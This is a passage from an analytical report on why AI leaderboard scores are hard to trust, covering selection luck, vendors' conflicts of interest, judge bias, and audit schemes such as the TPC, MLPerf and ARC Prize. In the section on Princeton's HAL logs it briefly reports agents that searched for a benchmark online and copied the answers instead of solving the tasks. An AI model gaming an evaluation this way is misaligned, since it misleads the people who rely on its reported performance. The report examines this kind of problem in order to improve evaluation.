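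Xu and colleagues imitated the leaderboard on a smaller scale. They drew 268 tasks at random from the full set of 500, with repeats allowed, ranked all the systems again and measured how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average down to allow for the smaller sample. The two systems tied for first place had scored 79.2%, which they estimate was 0.9 points too high.

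That correction is small, but the top scores are close together. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in a leading group and couldn't determine their order from the data. On the other benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

To check the method, they ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Unlike Yang and Chen, they don't need assumptions about hidden variants, but their correction therefore covers only the luck among systems on the leaderboard. If a company had already picked the best of several private attempts, the true error would be larger.

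A leaderboard's publisher can reduce this luck by adding tasks, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it from 0.9 points to 0.3 would take about 4,500 tasks instead of 500. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, since a model can be lucky on questions it has never seen. Xu and colleagues want leaderboards to publish corrected scores and the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. Yang and Chen want leaderboards to ask each company how many candidates it tried and whether it settled the list before seeing any results. They admit that a company could give a false number, and suggest testing the chosen model again on fresh data, which would work even if the company lied.

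## Can a ranking company be neutral when the ranked companies pay it?

Arena had no commercial product when Singh and colleagues audited it in early 2025. It launched one that September, and by June 2026 AI labs and other customers were paying it at a rate of $100 million a year. Other ranking companies also take money from the labs they rank, for private tests or for training data. A company in this position could favour a customer without selling places on its leaderboard, because it also decides what to test, what else to sell and who gets the data.

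### What Arena sells

Arena, then called LMArena, said its paid service, AI Evaluations, gives customers a detailed analysis of how users responded to their models, samples of the underlying feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates. Customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts, according to the research firm Sacra. Arena therefore earns more when labs test more.

Zhang's profile *LMArena*, written for the investment firm Contrary, gives Arena's valuation in the first of its three funding rounds. The HedgeCo.Net article *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) covers the other two.

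| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | no paid product |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and it can mislead. Felicis, which co-led the January funding round, wrote that Arena would exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. That must also be an annualised figure, since four months of sales at $30 million a year would bring in only $10 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has acknowledged that the revenue doesn't recur the way subscription revenue does. A lab that is unhappy with Arena can stop ordering tests.

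The public leaderboard is free. In an interview on the Latent Space podcast, *LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026), Angelopoulos called it both a charity and a loss leader, which is a product provided at a loss to bring in other business. "Loss leader" is more accurate, because the leaderboard attracts the visitors whose votes Arena analyses for paying customers. Sacra counts 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026, twice as many as in January.

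Angelopoulos also promised that no company can pay to get onto the leaderboard or to have a bad score removed. None of the critics discussed here has produced evidence that a lab bought a higher score. But Arena depends on a small group of customers. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among the main ones, and the reported revenue totals don't show how much each pays. Arena also buys from the labs, since it pays for the computing when visitors use their models. Angelopoulos said Arena gets only the discounts that any large customer would.

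### Who owns Arena

Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led Arena's October funding round, and both have backed labs that Arena ranks. Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2025, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI.

Such an investor may care more about the lab than about Arena. If a fund owns $100 million of Arena and $2 billion of a lab, a 5% rise in the lab's value would earn the fund as much as a doubling of Arena's. Still, investors don't run the leaderboard, and a fund with shares in several competing labs has less reason to favour any one of them. There is no sign that an investor has tried to influence a score.

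Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another large investor in AI companies, has been unusually close to Arena. Anjney Midha, then a partner there, gave the project grants, set up a legal entity for it and was its first chief executive, all before the founders had committed to starting a business. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) argued that no business will rely on AI systems "evaluated by their own creators", and listed staying neutral under commercial pressure as one of Arena's substantial challenges.

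Arena's third founder, the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, also co-founded Databricks, which has released its own language models, and Anyscale, whose 2023 leaderboard compared Anyscale's service with competing hosts. Zhang mentions both companies when describing Stoica's career, but the profile's section on conflicts of interest covers only Arena's sales to labs. Zhang argues there that Arena's easiest route to lasting profit is selling to the labs it ranks, and that even a suspicion of favouritism could damage its reputation.

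### Artificial Analysis and Design Arena

George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, the founders of Artificial Analysis, said in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that the company has two groups of customers. Businesses that use AI subscribe to its reports on questions such as whether to rent chips or pay a host. AI companies pay it to test their products privately. Hill-Smith said nobody pays to appear on the public site.

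The two groups probably give the company conflicting incentives. A business choosing a model wants accurate scores, whichever model comes out ahead, while an AI company would like its own model to do well. The more Artificial Analysis earns from subscribers, the less it should need to please AI companies, but the founders didn't say how much of its revenue comes from each group.

The company's early backers also had ties to the industry. Its seed money came from Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta in 2025. When a lab provides special access to a model for testing, Artificial Analysis repeats the tests through accounts the lab can't recognise, as it does with hosts. Hill-Smith said no lab had objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't manipulate the results.

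Anonymous accounts protect how a test is run, but not how it is designed. Artificial Analysis' main ranking combines nine tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent and has its own model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a ranking for cybersecurity work with an alliance of businesses. The launch partners were Collinear AI, IBM, NVIDIA and Vercel, and the ranking is based partly on benchmarks that partners contributed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). IBM and NVIDIA both make language models.

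The partners' tests may well be realistic, but small choices about tests can affect the ranking when models are close. If the main ranking weighted its nine tests equally, replacing one with a test on which a model scores nine points higher would raise that model's overall score by one point. In January 2026, Hill-Smith said the company aimed for a margin of error of the same size.

Design Arena, which ranks AI systems by blind votes on design work, depends even more on labs. Labs are its main paying customers, according to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*, and buy detailed performance data as well as access to the leaderboard. Design Arena's terms also let it sell what users write and share it with model makers. The company says it pairs models at random, hides their names, publishes their settings and marks scores with few votes as preliminary. Sacra judges these controls helpful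 but says they don't remove the incentive.

### When a ranker also sells training data

Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI hire people to write and grade the examples that labs use to train models. That work is a much bigger business than ranking. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in early 2026, about ten times Arena's, according to The Next Web. For such a company, a public benchmark is partly an advertisement. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* describes how Surge and Mercor use their public benchmarks to help sell data, research and private evaluation.

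A data company that ranks models can benefit without favoring one lab. If every model does badly at, say, legal work, the company can sell labs the examples they need to improve. It benefits again if its customers' scores then go up. Part of that rise may be real, and part may come from the customers' models learning the habits of the people who wrote and graded the test. A lab that bought equally good data elsewhere would get only the real improvement.

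#### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI calls its leaderboards SEAL, after its Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab. They use private questions and expert graders, which protects them from contamination and careless voting. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.8 billion, according to Zhang. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta.

The deal gave Scale a large shareholder whose models it ranks. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop buying its data services. Google probably worried more about Meta learning its training plans than about leaderboard scores, but the episode suggests that a data company can lose a lot of business if labs stop seeing it as neutral.

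Three months later, Scale launched another ranking, SEAL Showdown. It uses votes from contributors in more than 100 countries and breaks the results down by region, profession and age. A Scale product manager told Bloomberg that the contributors aren't paid for voting but get free access to expensive models (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). If some of them also produce training data for Scale's customers, they may prefer models that answer the way they themselves were taught to write.

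#### Surge attacks Arena

Surge AI has published a fierce attack on Arena, claiming that voters skim two answers for two seconds and pick the longer one with more bold text and emojis. Surge argues that AI needs careful graders instead of unpaid volunteers. It sells that kind of grading but doesn't mention that this gives it a stake in the argument. According to Angelopoulos, Arena competes with Surge, Mercor and Scale "for the same dollar", because labs use all of them to improve their models.

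Surge's main evidence is that it examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If it looked only at votes that picked a winner, two people choosing at random would disagree about as often. Either Arena's individual votes contain almost no information, or the 500 weren't typical. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes or who judged them, and it gives no data to support the two-second claim.

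Even very noisy votes can produce a good ranking. If voters picked the better answer only 55% of the time, a single vote would be almost useless, but across 10,000 votes the standard error would be half a percentage point, so the better model would stand out. But averaging reduces only random errors, so if most voters like long answers, more votes will just measure that preference more precisely.

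Surge has a stronger case on this second problem. In one of its examples, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. Arena acknowledges that style affects votes, and its Style Control feature adjusts scores for it, as the company explained when it announced its first funding round. The adjustment can correct for length and formatting, but not for whether a confident answer is true.

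### A simulation of two data companies

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) tested whether a data company might unintentionally favour its customers. Maini worked at the time for DatologyAI, which prepares training data for AI developers, so this critique of data companies came partly from inside the industry.

Bansal and Maini invented two companies, Alpha and Beta. OpenAI's GPT-4o stood in for Alpha's staff and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Beta's. They chose these two models because their Arena scores were almost the same. Each model wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of a small Mistral model (model A) on Alpha's answers and another (model B) on Beta's. Both copies answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which answer was better. The published counts cover 803 of those queries.

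| Judge | Preferred model A | Preferred model B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Alpha) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Beta) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Bansal and Maini define a judge's self-bias as the extra votes it gives its own company's model compared with the other judge, divided by all the votes that model received. For GPT-4o this is (407 − 314) / (407 + 314), or 12.9%. For Claude it is (489 − 396) / (489 + 396), or 10.5%.

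Both percentages come from the same gap of 93 votes, so they are not separate measurements of the two judges. Each judge cast 803 votes, so if GPT-4o gave model A 93 more votes than Claude did, Claude must have given model B 93 more than GPT-4o did. The percentages differ only because model B received more votes in total.

The experiment therefore can't show which judge is biased. If the two models were about equal, GPT-4o judged them fairly and Claude favoured its own model by about 11 points. If model B deserved 61% of the votes, Claude was fair and GPT-4o was biased. Each could also be biased by about 6 points. Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges favoured their own model, but GPT-4o's split of 407 to 396 could easily be chance. A panel of unconnected judges could have helped settle this.

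The gap between the two judges, 93 votes in 803, is nearly 12 percentage points, far more than chance would normally produce. It would also matter on a leaderboard, because on a scale like Arena's, model A led by 7 points when GPT-4o judged and trailed by 81 when Claude judged.

The simulation may exaggerate the effect that would occur with human writers and judges. Each model was trained on text from a single language model, which then acted as the judge, and language models tend to prefer text like their own. A real data company employs many people with different tastes, and a lab can mix their work with data from other suppliers. But Bansal and Maini deliberately tested the mildest case, in which neither company told its customers anything about the test. They also report seeing no such effect in the SEAL rankings at the time, although Scale customers OpenAI and Cohere had models in them.

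### The precedent of credit ratings

Companies and governments that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and S&P to rate the bonds, and investors use the ratings to judge how risky the bonds are. An agency with strict standards may lose business to a more generous one. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for about four years both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers.

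In a 2012 study, the accounting researchers Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this period as a natural experiment. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, the difference disappeared. S&P became more generous only where it had the strongest incentive to do so, with bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had weaker credit.

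Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. This figure from the 2008 financial crisis is more famous than the comparison from the 1970s, but it is weak evidence about the effect of fees, because a collapse in house prices would have made even an honest agency's ratings look wrong. The 1970s comparison is better evidence because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

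Concern for its reputation should discourage a ranking company from favouring customers. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, and a customer that pays $10 million of that will leave unless it gets a better score. If the company refuses, it earns $90 million. If it gives in, it keeps the full $100 million unless somebody finds out, in which case it loses everything. Giving in earns more on average if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If the customer paid $30 million, that threshold would rise to 30%. Reputation therefore works best as a restraint when a company has many small customers and favours are easy to detect. A changed score might be easy to detect, but a new test category that happens to suit a customer would be much harder to recognise as a favour.

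A credit rating agency can please all its customers by giving every bond a better rating, but a leaderboard has only one first place, so favouring one lab harms the others. Those labs may be paying too, and they have the money and expertise to investigate, which should help protect the leaderboard's neutrality. A small lab that pays nothing has less protection, because the paying labs have no reason to object to rules that help all of them at the small lab's expense.

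However, bond ratings face a harder test than AI rankings, because everyone can see that a rating was wrong when a highly rated company fails to pay its debts. Other tests will expose a wildly wrong AI ranking within days, but a small error, such as ranking a model third instead of sixth, may never come to light, particularly since leaderboards measure different things. US rating agencies must also keep their sales staff out of rating decisions, a rule that doesn't apply to AI leaderboards.

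Bond issuers can ask several credit rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most favourable one. Labs can similarly advertise whichever leaderboard ranks them highest. This misleads buyers even if every ranking company is honest, because the highest of several scores is likely to be inflated by luck. The same problem arises when a lab tests several variants of a model privately and picks the best.

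### What blind votes and open code leave open

Arena has a strong defence against the charge that it sells rankings. Users vote without knowing which models they are comparing, so they can't favour a customer. Arena has published the code that turns votes into scores, and it lists public models whether or not their makers pay. To raise a customer's score directly, Arena would have to add or remove votes, or run code different from what it published.

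An outsider would have trouble catching a small change of that kind. Arena's April 2026 policy states that anyone can audit the leaderboard with its public data, but Arena releases only up to 20% of the votes, according to Zhang. A score calculated from a random fifth of the votes has a standard error 2.2 times that of a score calculated from all of them. If Arena's own score had a standard error of 3 points, an auditor's would have one of nearly 7. The auditor would probably detect a 50-point change in a company's favour but could easily miss a 10-point one.

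Blind voting also doesn't affect which leaderboards Arena builds. In the Latent Space interview, Angelopoulos suggested that a company like Cognition could work with Arena by adding its coding agent, Devin, with its own harness. Arena could then show people that Devin was among the best at what it does, he said. The remark was casual, and voters might not have ranked Devin that highly. Adding it would have been useful to buyers, since Arena had mostly tested models without their makers' harnesses. But a company that sells evaluations has a reason to build the categories its customers want, which are the ones they expect to win.

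Paying customers also get information that helps them improve their models. Arena promises flexible prices for non-profits and developers of open-weight models, and says every model goes through the same evaluation. But a lab that can afford more testing learns more about what Arena's users like. Paying for that information may help its next model earn a higher score from real votes, even if everyone follows the rules.

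Arena now charges by the amount of testing, so a limit on private variants would probably reduce what its largest customers spend. This gives Arena a financial interest in opposing such a limit. But Arena rejected Singh and colleagues' proposed limit months before it had a paid product, so revenue from that product can't fully explain the decision.

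## What would let an outsider check a leaderboard score?

Arena publishes its scoring code but only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can follow its method but can't confirm a score. When a leaderboard uses fixed questions, publishing the questions and answers lets anyone rerun the test, but the questions soon end up in training data, where models can memorise them. Keeping them secret prevents this, but readers then have to take the grading on trust.

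Public and secret benchmarks have both had problems. Models could recite parts of the official fixes for SWE-bench Verified, which was public, and many errors in the mostly secret FrontierMath went uncorrected until June 2026.

### Secret questions, public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose a compromise. They divide a benchmark into its content, meaning the questions, the answers and the rules that turn answers into a score, and its design, meaning the ability it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Publishers should keep the content secret and make the design public. The paper compares five existing tests with this ideal:

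| Test | What stays secret | What outsiders can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college entrance exam | Current questions | Specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Designed for people, who can't memorise a whole test |
| NIST's face-recognition test | Test images, often even afterwards | Protocols, error rates and reports on demographic bias | Few details of the tasks |
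| Scale AI's SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad categories and general method | Scale also sells training data to AI labs |
| Chatbot Arena | Future prompts, which users haven't written yet | Scoring formula and some of the data | Private variants and unequal sampling |
| Stanford's HELM | Almost nothing | Prompts, outputs and grading code for 42 scenarios | Models can train on the questions |

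None of the five fully meets the ideal. The SAT and the NIST test come closest, and NIST has the further advantage of selling nothing it tests. Most of the authors work at Stanford, which created HELM, though they criticise HELM for exposing its questions. They also credit SEAL for its independence, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's 49% stake in Scale.

AI test questions are harder to keep secret than SAT questions. A student remembers a few questions at most, but an AI company receives the full text of every question when someone tests its model through the company's own service. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing questions regularly.

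They also draw on economic research about hiding the scoring rule. If a lab knows that a ranking gives coding a weight of 80% and mathematics 20%, it will work mainly on coding. If the publisher instead announces that it will toss a coin to choose between those weights and the reverse, a cautious lab will work on both. In the model they cite, hiding the weights this way can work better than the best fully disclosed rule when developers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does.

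On a vendor-run leaderboard, however, a hidden scoring rule would let the publisher choose the weights after seeing which ones favour its product. The paper is also inconsistent. It classes scoring rules as content, which it says should be secret, but elsewhere lists scoring methods among the things to publish. Publishing the rules is better for an outsider trying to check a score.

Keeping the questions secret stops labs from training on them, provided nobody leaks them, but the publisher can still write questions that suit its own product. Publishing the test's design lets critics object, for example, that a test of "office work" contains mostly spreadsheets, but it wouldn't have revealed the wrong answers in FrontierMath.

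### Audit trails, declarations and registered runs

Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail. The trail would include how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, any details that the grading code requires but the task doesn't mention, the precautions against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also give a score for those tasks alone. Labs' internal benchmarks would have to meet the same standard.

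The second score could matter a great deal, because a single average would hide any gap between a model's results on familiar and unfamiliar problems. Ganhotra cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older coding benchmarks, which found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like their training data and on those least like it.

An audit trail makes it harder for a company to advertise a score while keeping quiet about flaws it has found in the test. But the company still chooses the tasks and writes the trail, and it can look harder for flaws in tests where competitors score higher.

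A statement of financial interests is much easier to provide. It would list who paid for the test, who owns the publisher, and which ranked companies are its customers or shareholders. FrontierMath's mathematicians would have learned from such a statement that they were working for OpenAI. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and readers still have to guess how much to discount the score.

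Registration helps readers detect choices made after the results are in. Before testing, the evaluator publishes a dated plan that lists the systems, their versions and settings, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the main result it will report. If a vendor of AI code-review tools registered the F-score on all pull requests and later announced a win on F0.5 for security patches, readers would notice the switch. The vendor could still run a secret trial before registering, see which measure its product wins on, and register that one.

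Requiring a vendor to publish every run would stop it from reporting only its luckiest one. (Singh and colleagues similarly asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants.) The rule is hard to enforce if the vendor runs the test on its own machines, because nobody else can count the runs. It works better when someone else runs the test and keeps the records.

### A supervised exam for models

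*Benchmarking is Broken* combines several of these ideas in a system called PeerBench, modelled on supervised exams for people. *Benchmarking is Broken* describes a prototype that works roughly as follows:

1. A contributor writes a test and a program to grade it. The platform records a hash of both, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The contributor runs the test on every registered model, stores the answers and calculates the scores. Each model takes each test only once.
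3. At least three randomly chosen reviewers see small samples of the test, check them against the hash, rerun the grading and rate the test's quality from −1 to 2.
4. The platform retires old tests as new ones arrive, and publishes them with the answers, scores and reviews.

In the full version, contributors and reviewers would also deposit money, which they would lose for misconduct.

The hash prevents contributors from quietly changing the questions after seeing the results, and the single attempt prevents a lab from retrying a test until it gets a good score. Publication at the end allows the kind of outside checking that FrontierMath's secrecy prevented.

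The arrangement gives established contributors a lot of power, though. If *q* is a test's average rating and *ρ* its contributor's reputation, the test's weight in the ranking is

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)).

A test rated 0 gets a weight of 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200, while a test rated 0.8 from a newcomer with no reputation gets only 0.56. Reputation is a running total of past ratings plus bonuses, so a company could build up influence by submitting many acceptable tests. Reviewers earn their reputation by agreeing with the consensus and can see one another's ratings, which rewards copying.

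Testing each new model immediately creates another problem, because a contributor can write questions to help or hurt a model that already exists. The fairest method would be to test all models at once on unseen questions and then discard the questions. The paper acknowledges that this needs a constant supply of good questions and makes it hard to compare models from different rounds. The prototype prioritizes immediate testing.

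The prototype also falls short of a supervised exam. The paper calls for running models in a sealed environment, but contributors to the prototype send questions to services that the model makers control. A lab could log the questions or answer them with a different model.

Two of the authors work at Forest AI, and the others are at universities or a research centre. The authors suggest that the platform might fund itself by charging model makers for testing. That would bring back the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay the company that ranks them.

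### How database companies audit their tests

Database companies have had to solve many of the same problems. They publish speed tests through the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body whose members include companies that compete on those tests. TPC's *Submission Checklist* sets out the procedure for its main class of benchmarks:

1. The company that wants to publish a result contacts an independent auditor before it begins the test runs.
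2. It runs the test and writes a full disclosure report, which can take up hundreds of pages, with a short summary and supporting files.
3. The auditor examines the result and signs a letter of attestation.
4. The company sends everything to the TPC and pays a filing fee of $1,250, or $2,500 if it isn't a member.
5. The TPC posts the result, and only then may the company talk about it publicly.

An older set of rules, TPC's *Disclosure Requirements* for the TPC-D benchmark, adds a challenge period. For 60 days after a result was filed, any member could argue that it broke the specification. A technical board considered each challenge, and the members confirmed its decision.

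Under the rules in TPC (2024), would-be auditors must apply, take an exam and interview, and complete an apprenticeship before they are certified. The TPC also has a cheaper class of tests, including one for AI, in which a board of member companies can take the auditor's place in checking a result.

This procedure makes runs much harder to misreport, because an auditor checks them and competitors have the information and the motive to find mistakes. But the company chooses its own auditor, who may want to be hired again, much as a credit rating agency wants to keep its customers. The company also decides which results to submit, so readers can't tell from the TPC's list how many disappointing runs the company left out.

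### When competitors review each other

MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models, relies mainly on competitors to check the scores. MLCommons, an industry association, publishes new results for running models about every six months, according to its *MLPerf Inference*. Under the 2024 rules, companies register at least eight weeks ahead and submit their code, settings and result logs by a common deadline. Half an hour later, they all receive a summary of the results.

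The companies then have a week to file objections. Each has to review at least one competitor's submission, and the organisers pair companies that submitted similar numbers of results. An objection must identify the lines of code at fault and the rule they break. In the second week, the accused company replies and a committee considers the dispute. The committee tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If it can't, each submitting company gets one vote. If a tie persists and no neutral official can break it, a random number generator decides.

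In the third week, companies fix their code or withdraw, and in the fourth, MLCommons publishes all the remaining results together, along with the code. Companies can vote on objections to their own submissions. The justification given in the rules is that the committee works by "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest".

Under rules like MLPerf's, Zep would have seen Mem0's test code before publication and could have pointed out the set-up errors it later complained about.

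Rivals are good at catching one another's tricks but have less reason to object to rules that make all their results look better, and companies that buy AI systems have no seat on the committee unless they also submit results. Objections and votes stay confidential. The protection against selective reporting also has a gap, because companies see everyone's results on the day of the deadline and then have nearly three weeks to withdraw their own. A company that has lost badly can therefore remove its results from the table.

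MLCommons can also send an auditor. Its *MLPerf Audit Guidelines* have the auditor compare the machine's actual processors, memory and network cards with those in the submission, and confirm that it runs the same software. This works well for speed, which depends mostly on the code and hardware. An AI lab would be much more reluctant to let competitors inspect an unreleased model, though it could let them inspect its harness, settings and logs.

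MLCommons and the TPC both let outsiders run their tests informally, but they control how people describe the results. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, anyone who publishes an MLPerf score without submitting it for review must say that it is unverified. The TPC requires results from adapted versions of its tests to carry a notice that they aren't comparable with official results. Equivalent rules for AI leaderboards would have covered most of the vendors' memory scores.

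### Contracts that forbid publication

A customer who can repeat a test may still not be allowed to publish the result. A DeWitt clause in a contract forbids customers to publish performance tests without the seller's consent. It is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose comparison of database systems in the early 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. Oracle then put such a clause in its licence.

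At least one AI host has a similar term. Iterate.ai didn't name that host in its results, so readers can't repeat the test or avoid the host if it is bad.

A contract clause that lets customers publish test results only with the seller's consent can be almost as harmful as a complete ban. Suppose ten customers run honest tests, four find that a product is faster than its rivals, and the seller approves only those four for publication. The published tests are all independent and accurate, but together they mislead readers because the other six results are missing. The proposals for audit trails and registration can't fix this unless the contract changes.

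### ARC Prize verifies a few models

Some organisations already give outsiders more to check. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tests models on the ARC-AGI puzzles and publishes the scores on its Verified Leaderboard. Its policy divides the tasks into public ones, "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and fully private ones for a separate competition. The foundation requires model makers to agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, but admits that some may leak over time. It plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

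The foundation takes money from AI labs. To limit the conflict of interest, it lists its donors publicly and doesn't let them delay or edit results. Board members and staff have to declare any shares they hold in a lab and any advisory role or past or prospective job there, and they have to stay out of decisions about that lab. Three academics review the policy, although they don't check every score.

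Verifying scores is expensive, which limits how much can be checked. ARC Prize spends up to $10,000 on a run and does only one, so readers can't tell how much a score would vary between runs. It generally requires commercial services to have more than $10 million a month in revenue, because it thinks companies with many customers are less likely to build a model just for the test. A start-up with less revenue can use the Community Leaderboard, where scores are normally unverified, or publish its entire system as open source and hope that ARC Prize selects it.

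For those open-source entries, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks, and allows them to differ by up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. This should expose a system that has simply memorised the public tasks, but the 15-point allowance is wide enough to miss a smaller advantage.

ARC Prize also watches for leaks by tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. It reasons that a narrowing gap may mean models have seen the semi-private tasks. That makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier. On ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so a leak of the semi-private tasks would raise the score that is already higher and widen the gap.

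ARC Prize's policy only partly solves the problem of private variants. ARC Prize publishes an unreleased model's score within 30 days of the model's release, but sets no deadline for a model that never comes out. A lab could therefore have several candidates tested and release only the best. In the policy, ARC Prize warns labs not to use the test for repeated rounds of improvement, but doesn't specify how many models they may submit.

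### Princeton publishes the logs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton, uses existing benchmarks instead of secret tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. The team released the complete logs of what the agents did, which contain 2.5 billion tokens, and the harness that produced them.

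The logs showed agent behavior that wasn't visible in the scores. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face and looked up the answers instead of solving the tasks. Others used the wrong credit card when booking flights. One benchmark included an instruction not to guess, which lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score because the model withheld uncertain answers it had found.

Kapoor and colleagues also found a mistake in their own work through the logs. One of the agents they tested on airline customer service had access to leaked test data. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and removed the results. A reader who saw only the final score would have had no reason to suspect a problem. This is probably the best practical evidence for Ganhotra's audit trail, since a competent team with no product in the ranking still needed the logs to find its own error.

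Most of HAL's questions are public, so its openness doesn't prevent contamination. HAL also covers only a small part of the market. The nine models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were current in 2025, and testing each new generation requires another round of spending.

### None of 1,108 scores verified

VIDRAFT, a Korean AI start-up, examined the 44 official leaderboards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that contained any scores. It found 1,108 scores from 102 organisations, none of them marked as verified. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports the count, which circulated in October 2026.

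Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains that model makers add scores to their own pages, and that other people can propose additions. The site collects these scores into leaderboards. A score gets the "verified" badge only if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with the program Inspect AI, which produces a cryptographic token as proof. The token is optional, and Hugging Face describes the whole feature as a work in progress. Scores without the badge may still be accurate, and the badge does not rule out that a model had memorised the questions.

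EvalEval, another site that collects scores, uses "verified" to mean nearly the opposite. It gives a "verified" checkmark to results that an organisation submits through its own account. The mark confirms who sent the score, and when a vendor submits a score for its own product, the sender is the party with the most to gain.

VIDRAFT has a stake in the count. Its FINAL-Bench entries held first place on 11 of the 44 leaderboards, so the finding casts doubt on its own wins as well as other companies'. But VIDRAFT also gains if people distrust existing rankings, because it promotes a tool for evaluating AI systems, which its *AX-Ray, Finding Causal-Leakage Defects in Two General-Purpose Public Models* (2026) presents as a way to go beyond capability scores. It also launched a set of leaderboards for drug research two months before the count (VIDRAFT, 2026).

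VIDRAFT's count also included a comparison favourable to VIDRAFT. All 11 of VIDRAFT's first-place entries had notes on how the test was run, compared with 17 of the 33 from other organisations. Such notes are useful, but the model's maker usually writes them.

Anyone can repeat VIDRAFT's count, because Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* shows how to download the leaderboards. The total will change as people add scores.

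The published details also let readers examine VIDRAFT's wins. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it led by 0.12 points. The test has 12,032 questions, so the lead is about 14 questions. Blanco gives a standard error of about 0.42 points for the difference, assuming the two models' results are independent. The true standard error may be smaller because both models answered the same questions. But a 14-question lead would be statistically significant only if there were no more than roughly 50 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. That is very unlikely for two models that each got more than 1,400 wrong.

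On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, VIDRAFT's entry shows a score of 100 from a majority vote of 16 attempts. The model averaged 98.75 on single attempts, and the runner-up scored 97.70. If the runner-up's score is also a single-attempt average, a fair comparison would cut the lead from 2.30 points to 1.05.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented company, Larch, sells a coding agent and advertises that it solved 71% of the tasks on Larch's own benchmark. On its own, that number can't be checked. A fuller disclosure might look like this:

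| Item | What Larch discloses | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Larch sells the winning agent, wrote the tasks and paid for the test | Whether the named task writers also work on the agent |
| Plan | Dated 1 March: three runs per agent, one attempt per task, average score as the main result | Whether the published result follows the plan |
| Tasks | 200 secret tasks, with a hash published on 1 March and full release on 1 September; 40 public practice tasks | The practice tasks at once, and the hash after release |
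| Settings | Same time limit for both agents; the rival, Birch, saw its settings in advance and requested one change, which Larch made | Birch's account of the settings |
| Runs | Larch solved 142, 134 and 138 tasks; Birch solved 130, 133 and 127 | The averages and the variation between runs |
| Faulty tasks | Outside programmers found 12; Larch solved 11 of them on average, and Birch 5 | The scores without those tasks |
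| Logs | Practice runs now, all six test runs on 1 September | Copied answers, timeouts and grading mistakes |

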